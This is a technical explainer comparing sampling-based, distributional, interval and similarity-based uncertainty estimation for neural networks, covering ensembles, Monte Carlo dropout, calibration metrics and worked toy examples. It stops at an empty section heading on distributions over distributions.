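# Comparing sampling-based, distributional, interval and similarity-based uncertainty estimation for neural networks

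## What the four families measure

Uncertainty estimation for neural networks means giving each prediction a measure of how far it may be wrong. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples until the function maps inputs to roughly the right outputs. Given a new input, a plain network returns only an answer, but people who use networks in medical imaging or vehicle control need to know which answers to double-check. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) describes the purpose of an uncertainty estimate as letting people ignore a doubtful prediction or hand it to a human expert.

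Sampling-based methods compare several predictions for the same input, distributional methods train the network to output a probability distribution, interval methods construct a range meant to contain the answer, and similarity-based methods measure how far the input lies from the training data. All four results are called uncertainty, but they measure different quantities, and drawing a conclusion about error from any of them requires an assumption.

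### Why a single output is not enough

In regression, where the network predicts a number, the gap is obvious. An output of 7.2 looks the same whether the training data held a thousand similar cases or none. Classification is trickier, because a classifier's output already looks like a set of probabilities. The last layer computes one score z_k for each class k, and the softmax function turns the scores into

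p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The softmax values are positive and sum to one for any set of scores, even when the input belongs to no class. Gawlikowski and colleagues give the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. The softmax divides all of the probability between cat and dog, and the formula allows a split of 99 to 1.

How well softmax probabilities match actual accuracy is an empirical question, and the findings have changed. In 2021, Gawlikowski and colleagues wrote that deeper networks tend to put too much probability on their top class. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that newer image classifiers tended to be underconfident on familiar data. On corrupted images, the newer models' accuracy fell, but so did the gap between their confidence and accuracy, while the gap grew for older models. The newer models' accuracy may have fallen towards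 a confidence level that was too low to begin with, in which case the smaller gap is more a coincidence than evidence that the networks detected the corruption.

A correction fitted on familiar data also does not carry over reliably to unfamiliar data. Temperature scaling, the usual correction, divides every score z_k by one constant, chosen so that probabilities match frequencies on held-out examples. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied it to models for satellite imagery, using a constant fitted on clean images, and then degraded the images with cloud. The constant did not account for cloud, and one model's calibration error under heavy cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after it.

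### Noise and ignorance

A softmax probability of 0.5 for "cat" can arise because the photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell, or because the animal resembles nothing in the training set. The first case is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data and which more data of the same kind would not remove. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce.

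For regression there is an exact version. Let w range over the models that fit the training data plausibly, each predicting a mean μ_w(x) and a noise variance σ²_w(x) at input x. The law of total variance then gives

Var[y | x] = E_w[σ²_w(x)] + Var_w[μ_w(x)].

The left term of the sum is the average noise the models predict, which is the aleatoric part. The right term is how much their means differ, which is the epistemic part. Classification has a similar split based on entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual predictions plus the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which is how much the answer would reveal about which model is right. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) give both formulas in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* and stress that the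 entropy split is a modelling convention that the data don't determine.

Whether noise counts as irreducible depends on what is known, measured and modeled. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict better than chance. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that "irreducible" noise can shrink when a newly measured feature is added to the input. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes variability that counts as noise in one model but becomes structure in a richer model that tracks more hidden variables.

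Researchers also disagree about how to classify the misfit left by a model that is too simple for the data, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, reports that some count this misfit as aleatoric because more data won't remove it, while others count it as epistemic because a better model would.

A stronger objection is to calling epistemic uncertainty "reducible". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case with no noise and a total uncertainty of log 2, equivalent to one fair coin flip. Under the mutual-information definition, all of it is epistemic. Unlimited further data from the conditions of use leaves it at log 2, although a single observation of another kind removes it. So "epistemic" cannot mean both the mutual-information term and the part that vanishes with more training data. Anyone trying to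 reduce the uncertainty therefore needs to ask which data would help and how to get them.

### Four test inputs

The distinction is usable when the features and the model class are held fixed. A toy regression with one number x as input and one number y as output illustrates it at four values of x.

At **A** the training data are plentiful and y has Gaussian noise around its mean with standard deviation 1. At **B** the data are just as plentiful but the standard deviation is 3. At **C** the data are also plentiful, and y is near −5 or +5 equally often. **D** lies in a region with no training data.

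| Input | Noise an ideal estimate would report | Epistemic uncertainty | Smallest region holding 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | standard deviation 1 | near zero | mean ± 1.6 |
| B | standard deviation 3 | near zero | mean ± 4.9 |
| C | two peaks, near −5 and +5 | near zero | two short pieces, one around each peak |
| D | unknown | large | wide, but the data do not fix how wide |

At C, the usual summaries are correct but misleading. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 5, but a Gaussian with those values puts 38% of its probability within 2.5 units of zero, where no answer falls. An unbroken range holding 90% of the answers has to run from about −5 to about +5, almost exactly as wide as the range at B, so width alone cannot distinguish B from C.

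The uncertainty at D has no single correct value, because the function might continue smoothly from the neighbouring points or jump by a hundred. A finite range requires an assumption about how fast the function can change. More data from the places already sampled would not change the uncertainty at D, but one measurement at D would reduce it a great deal.

### The four families

**Sampling-based methods** measure the spread among several predictions for one input. The predictions come from separately trained networks (a deep ensemble) or from random variants of a single network, as in Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units on each run. The assumption is that models disagree where they are likely to be wrong.

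**Distributional methods** train one network to output the parameters of a probability distribution, such as a mean and a variance, in a single forward pass (one run from input to output). They measure uncertainty by the width of that distribution. Evidential networks output a distribution over possible distributions, which their designers intend to express epistemic uncertainty.

**Interval methods** produce a range of values, or a set of candidate classes, meant to contain the true answer with a stated frequency. Conformal prediction, the best-known interval method, uses errors on held-out data to set the size of the range. Its guarantee holds on average over inputs, provided the held-out and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability.

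**Similarity-based methods** measure how familiar an input is, meaning how near it lies to the training data in feature space (the network's internal representations). *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti et al., 2023) points out that the density of training data in feature space does not separate clear familiar inputs from ambiguous ones, because their densities overlap. Even a perfect familiarity score could flag D and still give A, B and C the same value.

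This four-way division comes from Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, a paper at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. They compare the families on five properties:

| Family | Sampling-free | Distribution-free | Real-time | Task-agnostic | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | no | yes | no | yes | no |
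| Distribution | yes | no | yes | yes | – |
| Interval | yes | no | yes | yes | – |
| Similarity | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The authors' own method | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The choice of columns makes sense in light of the last row, which is a fifth method that Choi and colleagues propose themselves. It estimates uncertainty from a geometric constraint on the network's output, and it gets a tick in every column. The sampling-free and real-time columns agree in every row, so the table in effect counts one property twice. The "no" for interval methods under distribution-free is hard to reconcile with the paper's text. There, Choi and colleagues write that quantile regression, an interval method, works without explicit distributional assumptions and that conformal prediction gives valid coverage for arbitrary models. The interpretability criterion is applied even more loosely.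 They call their own score interpretable because its size has a clear meaning, and by that standard a range that contains the answer nine times in ten should also qualify. Similarity methods get a "no" under task-agnostic because they use class prototypes or density estimates, which Choi and colleagues think do not extend naturally to regression.

Gillis and Trappenberg sort the field differently, along two axes. One is the mechanism that generates the predictions: explicit members, random draws from a distribution over weights, or a closed-form calculation in one pass. The other is how much of the network takes part, ranging from a single deterministic network, to a shared body with several last layers, to entirely separate networks. In the resulting grid, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout fall into different rows, while evidential networks share a cell with methods that measure feature-space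 distance. Conformal prediction is not in the grid because it can be applied to any predictor. Their grouping is better for understanding why one ensemble's disagreement is more informative than another's. The four-way split is more useful for interpreting a reported number, since it sorts methods by the quantity they measure. Its families overlap in practice. For example, a deep ensemble whose members each output a mean and a variance belongs to two of them.

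### Yardsticks

**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all the cases to which a classifier assigns 80%, about 80% should turn out right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups N predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. The result depends on how the bins are drawn. It also says nothing about usefulness, because a classifier that returns the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated and cannot tell one input from another. For regression Choi and colleagues bin cases by stated uncertainty and compare the average uncertainty in each bin with the average error.

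**Coverage** is the share of cases in which the true answer falls inside the predicted range or set. Marginal coverage averages over all inputs, while conditional coverage is calculated for a particular input or group. The difference can be large. Suppose half of all inputs are like A and half like B, and a method with a 90% coverage target always reports its prediction ± 3.84. This range contains practically every true answer at A and 80% at B, so marginal coverage meets the target but conditional coverage at B is 10 percentage points below it.

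Some papers check how often the answer falls within one, two and three stated standard deviations, and compare the results with the Gaussian figures of 68%, 95% and 99.7%. This check is misleading at C, where every answer lies within two correct standard deviations, so a correct estimate gives 100% coverage instead of 95%.

**Interval width** has to be reported alongside coverage, because an infinitely wide interval always contains the true value. If two methods have equal coverage, the one with narrower intervals is more informative.

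**Proper scoring rules** grade a whole predicted distribution with one number, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution. The log likelihood is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to what happened. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's cumulative distribution F with the outcome y,

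CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, the units are those of y, and for a forecast of a single point it reduces to the absolute error.

The two rules penalize mistakes differently. When the predicted mean is correct, reporting a standard deviation of 1 at B, where the true value is 3, lowers the expected log likelihood by 2.90. Reporting 3 at A, where the true value is 1, lowers it by only 0.65. Both mistakes worsen the expected CRPS by 0.27. A ranking by log likelihood therefore depends heavily on how each method behaves when it is overconfident. For classification, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, serves a similar purpose.

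**AUROC** is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The positive cases may be wrong answers or out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning kinds of input absent from the training data. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since AUROC averages over every possible cutoff, many papers also report the **false-positive rate at 95% detection**, which is the share of ordinary inputs flagged when the cutoff is set to catch 95% of the OOD inputs. Some papers swap the roles of the two groups, which changes the figure.

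AUROC depends only on how the uncertainties are ordered, so it does not measure calibration. For example, four predictions might have errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and stated standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The uncertainties rank the errors perfectly, but each error is ten times its stated standard deviation, so a range of ± 2 standard deviations around each prediction contains none of the four answers. Multiplying all the uncertainties by ten would correct the scale in this example without changing the order.

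In practice, such a multiplier does not always fix poor calibration. Choi and colleagues fitted one per method on held-out data before testing four methods on estimating depth from photographs. Their own method still had the best rank correlation between uncertainty and error, 0.54, and the worst calibration error, 0.216.

**Selective prediction** means answering only when uncertainty is low enough and abstaining otherwise. A risk–coverage curve plots the error among answered cases against the share of cases answered. (This "coverage" is unrelated to interval coverage, so "share answered" is the safer phrase.) In the example of four predictions, answering only the two most certain cases cuts the average error from 2.5 to 1.5, and the tenfold mistake in scale does not change the curve. The mistake matters when someone sets the cutoff from the stated numbers. A user who accepts any prediction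 with a stated standard deviation below 0.5, expecting errors of about that size, would accept all four.

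## Sampling-based methods and disagreement between predictions

Many different networks can fit the same training data. Random choices during training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, lead to different solutions, and Gawlikowski and colleagues note that these can give quite different predictions for the same input. Sampling-based methods use those differences, with either several trained networks or substitutes that need less computation.

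### The Bayesian average

Bayesian statistics gives an exact recipe for combining the networks. It starts with a prior p(w), a probability distribution over the weights that someone chooses before seeing any data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that each network assigns to the training data D. The result is the posterior,

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w),

which is high for networks that fit the data and had a reasonable prior probability. The prediction for a new input x averages over all networks, weighted by the posterior:

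p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw ≈ (1/M) Σ_m p(y | x, w_m).

The sum on the right approximates the integral with M networks drawn at random from the posterior.

A modern network can have millions of weights, and the integral has no closed form. Even an exact answer would be ideal only under certain assumptions. One is that the true function is among the candidates, as Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) point out in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. If it isn't, exact Bayesian averaging guarantees nothing about inputs from a new source.

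### Four ways to obtain several predictions

Variational Bayesian networks replace the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w), usually a separate Gaussian for each weight. Training adjusts the mean and standard deviation of every weight, which doubles the number of parameters, so as to minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(q ‖ posterior) = ∫ q(w) log[q(w) / p(w | D)] dw.

Training maximizes an equivalent quantity that doesn't require the posterior. To predict, the user draws several sets of weights from q, runs the network with each, and averages the outputs. A common weakness of the method is that a single Gaussian can cover one solution and miss the rest with little penalty. This happens because the penalty is severe where q places probability and the posterior has almost none, but regions where q places almost none add little to the integral, however much posterior probability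 they hold.

Stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian (SWAG) fits a Gaussian to the values the weights take as they move around a solution late in an ordinary training run. At prediction time, it draws networks from this Gaussian. Gillis and Trappenberg credit SWAG with good calibration on familiar data from a single training run, but its samples also stay around one solution.

Monte Carlo dropout needs even less. Dropout began as a guard against overfitting: each training step sets randomly chosen units to zero, so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Normally people switch it off for prediction. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, keep it on:

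1. Train the network with dropout before every weight layer, and with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.
2. For a new input, choose random units to drop and run the network.
3. Repeat this T times with fresh random choices. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots and found that ten give a reasonable estimate.
4. Take the average output as the prediction, and the variance of the outputs plus a constant 1/τ as its uncertainty.

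Their justification treats dropout as a variational method. They let q be the distribution produced by taking fixed weight matrices and zeroing random columns. The target is the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, which is a layered probability distribution over functions. Estimating the data term of the variational objective with one random mask per example, and approximating the prior term by a penalty on squared weights, gives the loss that people already minimize when they train with dropout and weight decay. The constant comes out as

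τ = p l² / (2Nλ),

where p is the probability of keeping a unit, l a length-scale set by the prior, N the number of training examples and λ the strength of the weight decay. The noise variance 1/τ is the same for every input.

Deep ensembles drop the Bayesian derivation. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train M separate networks, five by default, each from its own random starting weights and with its own random ordering of the data. For regression, network m outputs a mean μ_m(x) and a variance σ²_m(x), and training minimizes

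½ log σ²_m(x) + (y − μ_m(x))² / (2σ²_m(x)).

This loss rises when the variance is too small or too large for the error. At prediction time the user averages the predicted distributions. Older ensembles often trained each member on a random resample of the data. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their results worse. They also trained on inputs slightly altered to increase the loss. This helped on some datasets, and they regard it as optional.

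### Splitting the spread

The earlier formula for total variance has a simple version for an ensemble. Suppose someone picks one of M members at random and draws an answer from its Gaussian. The average squared answer is the average of σ²_m + μ²_m, and subtracting the square of the overall mean μ* leaves the variance:

σ*² = (1/M) Σ (σ²_m + μ²_m) − μ*²
= (1/M) Σ σ²_m + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ*)².

The second line follows because the variance of the members' means equals the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. As before, the line's left term is the noise and its right term is the disagreement.

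If five ensemble members predict means of 9, 9.5, 10, 10.5 and 11, each with variance 1, the overall mean is 10 and the average variance is 1. The squared deviations of the means from 10 are 1, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 1, which average 0.5. The total variance is therefore 1.5, of which 1 comes from the members' own variances and 0.5 from the disagreement between their means.

An ensemble whose members each output a single number has only the right term, the spread between their predictions, which can make its ranges much too narrow. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five such networks on Year Prediction MSD, a dataset of songs and their release years, and built nominal 80% ranges from the spread alone. The ranges contained only 20% of the true years. On the Boston housing dataset, the average negative log likelihood, where lower is better, was 17.28 for five single-number networks and 10.61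 for ten. One network with a learned variance scored 2.55, and five of those scored 2.41. Most of the improvement came from learning the noise rather than from adding networks.

The entropy split for classification takes a similar form. Write p_m for member m's class probabilities and p̄ for their average. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ KL(p_m ‖ p̄).

The right term is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), which credits the split to Depeweg and colleagues, explains that fixing one network removes any doubt about which network is right, so the entropy that remains is that network's estimate of the noise. The left term averages this entropy over the networks because nobody knows which one is right.

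Suppose two members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of mutual information. If both members instead give 0.5, the average and its entropy are unchanged, but each member's own entropy is 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. Distinguishing the two cases therefore requires splitting the total entropy into the members' own entropy and the mutual information.

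It is less clear whether mutual information is the right measure of ignorance. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) identify several incoherencies in the two entropy terms and question whether total uncertainty should split into a sum at all. For example, an ensemble of many members whose probabilities for "cat" are spread evenly from 0 to 1 looks about as undecided as an ensemble can. Yet its mutual information is only 0.28 bits, roughly half that of the pair at 0.9 and 0.1. The maximum of 1 bit goes to an ensemble in which half the members say 0 and half say 1, even though this rules out every probability in between. Mutual information therefore increases with polarization, which is related to ignorance but distinct from it.

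### From disagreement to ignorance

The formulas divide up the spread of the predictions, but treating disagreement as a sign of ignorance requires further assumptions. Networks that fit the training data must agree where the data constrain them and differ elsewhere, the sampled networks must represent all the networks that fit, and a handful of them must be enough.

Networks that fit the same data can differ only slightly where data are plentiful, so strong disagreement is good evidence that the data don't determine the answer. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they do. If every member of an ensemble is a straight line, a large dataset fixes the slope, and all the members agree at D even if the true function bends sharply there. Real networks are more flexible, but members of an ensemble usually share an architecture and a dataset, so they can still agree on a wrong answer. When Lakshminarayanan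 and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters, the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

How well the sampled networks represent all the networks that fit the training data depends heavily on the method. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained networks from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then made variants of individual trained networks by applying dropout, by drawing weights from Gaussians fitted to recent weights (much as SWAG does), and by stepping in random directions from the trained weights. The variants' predictions stayed close to those of the original network, while the predictions of networks trained from separate starts differed far more at the same accuracy.

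The gap was also large on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on SVHN, a dataset of digit images, and measured the divergence between five predictions using a quantity equal to the mutual-information term up to scaling. The divergence was 0.384 for separately trained networks, 0.155 for steps in random directions, and 0.087 and 0.034 for the two Gaussian methods. This comparison did not include dropout, but other work supports the same diagnosis. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) cites a 2019 paper in which Zhang and colleagues attributed dropout's poor calibration to too little diversity among its sampled networks.

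A common explanation is that good solutions sit in separate valleys of the loss, and that dropout and single Gaussians explore only one valley. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) complicate this explanation in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*. They sampled the posterior as accurately as they could with full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over a surface shaped by the posterior and records its position at intervals. As the run gets longer, the distribution of recorded positions converges to the posterior. On CIFAR-10, the computation equalled more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training, so the method is useful as a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

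| Method | Test images given the same top class as the reference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One reference run against the other two | 94.0% | 89.6% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 91.5% | 88.5% |
| Variational network | 88.8% | 86.5% |
| Single network | 85.5% | 83.4% |

The ensemble, which has no Bayesian derivation, came closer to the Bayesian average than the variational method designed to approximate it. Separate valleys are only part of the reason. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities, a single long run of the sampler captured nearly as much variety as several runs from different starts, so one connected region of good solutions can evidently contain very different functions. Fort and colleagues also found a hint of this when they saw predictions change along curved paths of low loss between separately trained networks. Dropout is therefore limited more by how little of its region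 it covers than by staying in one region.

A method that closely approximates the Bayesian average is not necessarily trustworthy either. On corrupted versions of the test images, the reference sampler reached 70.9% accuracy, against 77.0% for the deep ensemble and 71.0% for a single network. Izmailov and colleagues also found that changing the shape of the prior over weights made little difference, and they conclude that the architecture matters more than this prior in determining which functions are plausible. Networks trained from five random starts share the same architecture, so the spread of their predictions cannot reveal an error that comes from it.

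Dropout has a further difficulty, because someone has to choose the dropout rate. Take a single linear unit with output Σ w_i x_i, drop each term with probability q, and divide the surviving terms by 1 − q to preserve the mean. The variance over random masks is

(q / (1 − q)) · Σ (w_i x_i)².

Raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies this variance by 2.25. The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula, so more data can reduce the spread only by changing the weights. The spread also grows with the size of the input, whether or not there are training data nearby. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues similarly object that a sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the data, whereas the dropout rate is picked by hand. They find it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble with shared weights.

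In deeper networks, training can partly offset the choice of dropout rate. Gal and Ghahramani compared rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The networks used tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs. The higher rate gave more uncertainty early in training, but by the end both rates gave almost the same uncertainty. A later variant, concrete dropout, learns the rate from the data as another parameter.

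A handful of networks is nearly enough for the averaged prediction, but very few for estimating the spread. On ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error of 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. For the spread, consider the example with five means from 9 to 11. If those means are Gaussian draws from a larger population of possible networks, the 95% confidence interval for that population's variance runs from 0.22 to 5.2. An estimate that loose can still separate D from A if their spreads differ by a factor of a hundred, but it is a poor basis for setting the width of an interval.

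### How much do ensembles add?

Gillis and Trappenberg summarize three papers arguing that ensembles help less than they appear to. Ashukha and colleagues (2020) showed that the usual scores on data similar to the training data overstate the gains unless the comparison controls for calibration at test time. Rahaman and Thiery (2021) found that the advantage shrinks once the members are properly calibrated. Abe and colleagues, in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), found that much of the benefit can be achieved with less computation.

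Averaging several overconfident networks lowers the top probability wherever they disagree. Temperature scaling also lowers it, using a single constant. When an ensemble is compared with an uncorrected single network, some of the ensemble's improvement in calibration could therefore have come from temperature scaling the single network, with almost no extra computation.

One reply is that rescaling cannot create the between-member term. A single network outputs one distribution, and under the definitions in *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification*, a learner with one distribution has zero epistemic uncertainty. The 0.9-and-0.1 pair and the 0.5-and-0.5 pair would look identical after averaging, whatever the temperature. On the empirical side, Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, based on independent benchmarks that include shifted data. Ray and Srivastava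 cite a comparison by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori in which ensembles separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty better than dropout and two other sampling methods.

These replies answer the calibration objection better than they answer Abe and colleagues. They show that an ensemble measures something a single network does not, but whether that justifies four extra training runs depends on the task and on how well methods that need less compute perform.

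### Dropout against an ensemble in crash simulation

A recent engineering comparison found unfavorable results for ensembles. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) trained networks to imitate a slow physical simulation of a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier, using 85 simulations for training and five for testing. The networks took the thicknesses of two steel parts as inputs and predicted how the whole beam deforms over 101 time steps. Chavare evaluated the uncertainty estimates at one point on the front face, which moves by roughly 180 mm.

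The dropout network learned its own dropout rates and made 50 passes per test case. The ensemble had ten members with the same architecture and no dropout. For both methods, the band extended two standard deviations on either side of the mean, so the target coverage was about 95%.

| | Dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.50% | 2.89% |
| Coverage | 100% | 42.2% |
| Average width of the band | 13.75 mm | 7.65 mm |

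The ensemble's reported error is the average of its ten members' errors. Nine had errors of about 2.5%, and one, which trained badly, had an error of 6.69%. On two test runs, the nine good members agreed almost perfectly but were wrong in the same direction. The uncertainty bands for those runs were 2.4 and 3.7 mm wide and contained the true curve at 5% and 6% of the time steps. Chavare concludes that disagreement cannot detect a bias the members share, which is the weakness in treating agreement as a sign that a prediction is reliable.

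The ensemble's design probably made the result worse. Its members predicted positions without variances, so the band reflected only the disagreement between members. In the 2016 experiments, nominal 80% ranges built this way contained 20% of the answers. A variance output could have been trained on the remaining error, since the nine good members were still off by about 2.2% on their own training data. The study is therefore good evidence against using raw spread as an interval, but weaker evidence against full ensembles, whose members also predict variances.

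Dropout achieved perfect coverage, but its bands were between 12.6 and 15.3 mm wide on every run, and the narrowest belonged to a run with an above-average error of 4.86%. A fixed band of about 14 mm might have achieved the same coverage, so the result supports the overall size of dropout's uncertainty more than its ability to tell hard cases from easy ones.

The ensemble's bands varied in width and were 10 to 11 mm wide on three of the runs, mostly because of the badly trained member. The table lists one part in each of those three designs as thicker than 2.6 mm, the upper limit of the stated range. If the table is right, the ensemble's members disagreed more on exactly the designs outside the range, while dropout's bands were about the same width inside and outside it. But swapping the two thickness columns would bring all three designs within range, so the columns may be mislabelled.

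Five test simulations are too few for firm conclusions. The 101 time steps of one crash are strongly correlated, since a prediction that drifts away from the true curve tends to stay away, so the study has closer to five trials than 505. Even if those five were independent, success in all five would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 55%.

### What the family reports at A to D

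Suppose A, B and C each supply a third of a large training set, and the networks fit the averages well. The standard deviations reported at the four test inputs are then roughly as follows.

| Input | Spread of single-number networks | Dropout with one noise constant | Ensemble with learned variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | near 0 | 3.4 | 1 |
| B | near 0 | 3.4 | 3 |
| C | near 0 | 3.4 | 5 |
| D | depends on how the networks extrapolate | at least 3.4 | depends on how the means and variances extrapolate |

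Networks that output a single number and are trained on squared error all learn the mean, so their predictions agree at A, B and C and don't capture the noise. Basic dropout adds the same noise variance at every input. The best-fitting value for the three inputs is the average of their variances, (1 + 9 + 25)/3 ≈ 11.7, or a standard deviation of 3.4, which is far too large at A and too small at C. An ensemble with learned variances gets all three standard deviations right, though its Gaussian members cannot represent the two peaks at C.

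People usually choose sampling-based methods for inputs like D, far from the training data, but the uncertainty reported there depends on details that the data don't determine. In a small test by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, combining five networks improved the uncertainty most at inputs far from the points. The size of the spread can also depend heavily on the network's design, as Gal and Ghahramani found with networks trained on carbon dioxide data. With ReLU units, which pass positive values through unchanged and set negative ones to zero, the uncertainty kept growing with distance from the data. With tanh units it levelled off, and they plotted eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible.

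## Distributional methods and what a predicted distribution can express

In the experiments by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, most of the gain in log likelihood came from having each network output a variance. Distributional methods also output a variance, or a richer description of the distribution, but need only one network and one forward pass.

### A mean and a variance

The simplest version for regression outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). A function such as softplus, log(1 + e^z), keeps the variance positive. Training minimizes the same Gaussian negative log likelihood used for deep ensemble members, in which the squared error is divided by twice the variance. On average, this loss is lowest when μ is the true mean and σ² is the true variance. A flexible network with enough data should therefore predict a standard deviation of 1 at A and 3 at B.

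Training can stall far from that optimum. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022), Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues trained a network on the curve 0.4 sin(2πx) with noise of standard deviation 0.01. With a squared-error loss, the network reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian loss, it still missed part of the curve after 10 million updates, and other optimizers and architectures gave the same result.

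The cause is the gradient of the loss with respect to the mean, (μ − y)/σ². Early in training, the network fits roughly a straight line, and the variance grows to match the misfit. The network then begins to fit one end of the curve, and the variance there shrinks. Suppose that errors have fallen to 0.01 in that region but are still 0.28 elsewhere, and that the variance matches the squared error in both places. The gradient then has magnitude 0.01/0.01² = 100 at each well-fitted point and 0.28/0.28² ≈ 3.6 at each badly fitted point. Training therefore mostly improves the fit where it is already good, which shrinks the variance there and widens the gap between the gradients. Seitzer and colleagues compare this to drawing training examples unevenly. In their experiment, the effective chance of drawing a point from the badly fitted region fell from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

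Their correction, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β) and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient for the mean becomes

(μ − y) / σ^(2 − 2β).

Setting β = 0 gives the original loss, and β = 1 trains the mean exactly as squared error would. With β = 0.5, both points in the example pull with strength 1. Seitzer and colleagues found that 0.5 generally gave the best trade-off between accuracy and log likelihood. They use the weighted loss only for training and advise monitoring progress with the original loss.

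Giving less weight to points with high variance is sensible when the variance is real noise, since an answer at B gives less information about the mean than an answer at A. But the loss can also give less weight to points where the network has not yet learned the curve. Seitzer and colleagues found this on a dataset for predicting the motion of objects, where the Gaussian loss led the network to assign high variance to a fraction of the examples and largely ignore them. These were the most important examples to model, because they contained the non-trivial physical interactions. Predicted variance that people interpret as aleatoric uncertainty can therefore include a good deal of misfit.

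### Two peaks need a mixture

No change to the weighting helps at C, because even the best-fitting Gaussian has its peak at 0, between the two groups of answers.

A mixture density network can represent the two peaks. It outputs K weights, K means and K variances, and combines them as

p(y | x) = Σ_k w_k(x) N(y; μ_k(x), σ_k²(x)),

where N(y; μ, σ²) is the Gaussian density and a softmax makes the weights sum to one. Training minimizes −log p(y | x). If each peak at C has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best single Gaussian has an average negative log likelihood of 3.03, while two components at −5 and +5 achieve 1.42. The mixture thus gives the answers that occur about five times the density, in the geometric mean. At A and B the two components can coincide, so the extra flexibility costs nothing there in principle.

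The user has to choose K, the number of components. The loss also has no lower limit, because the likelihood grows without bound when a component is centered exactly on one training answer and its variance shrinks toward zero. Setting a minimum variance prevents this.

The variance of the mixture at C is 0.25 from within the components plus 25 from the distance between their means. An ensemble's variance splits into noise and disagreement in the same way, but here both parts are noise. Whether a spread between means represents ignorance depends on how the means were obtained and can't be determined from the arithmetic alone.

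### Why one distribution leaves out ignorance

A classifier's output of 0.5 doesn't show whether it is based on four similar examples or 4,000, and predicted Gaussians and mixtures have the same limitation. According to *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019), a model trained by Gaussian likelihood doesn't capture its epistemic uncertainty.

The gap is even wider at D. The loss is a sum over training examples, none of which is near D, so the predicted distribution there depends on weights fitted to examples elsewhere. It could be wide or very narrow without changing the training loss.

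### A distribution over distributions

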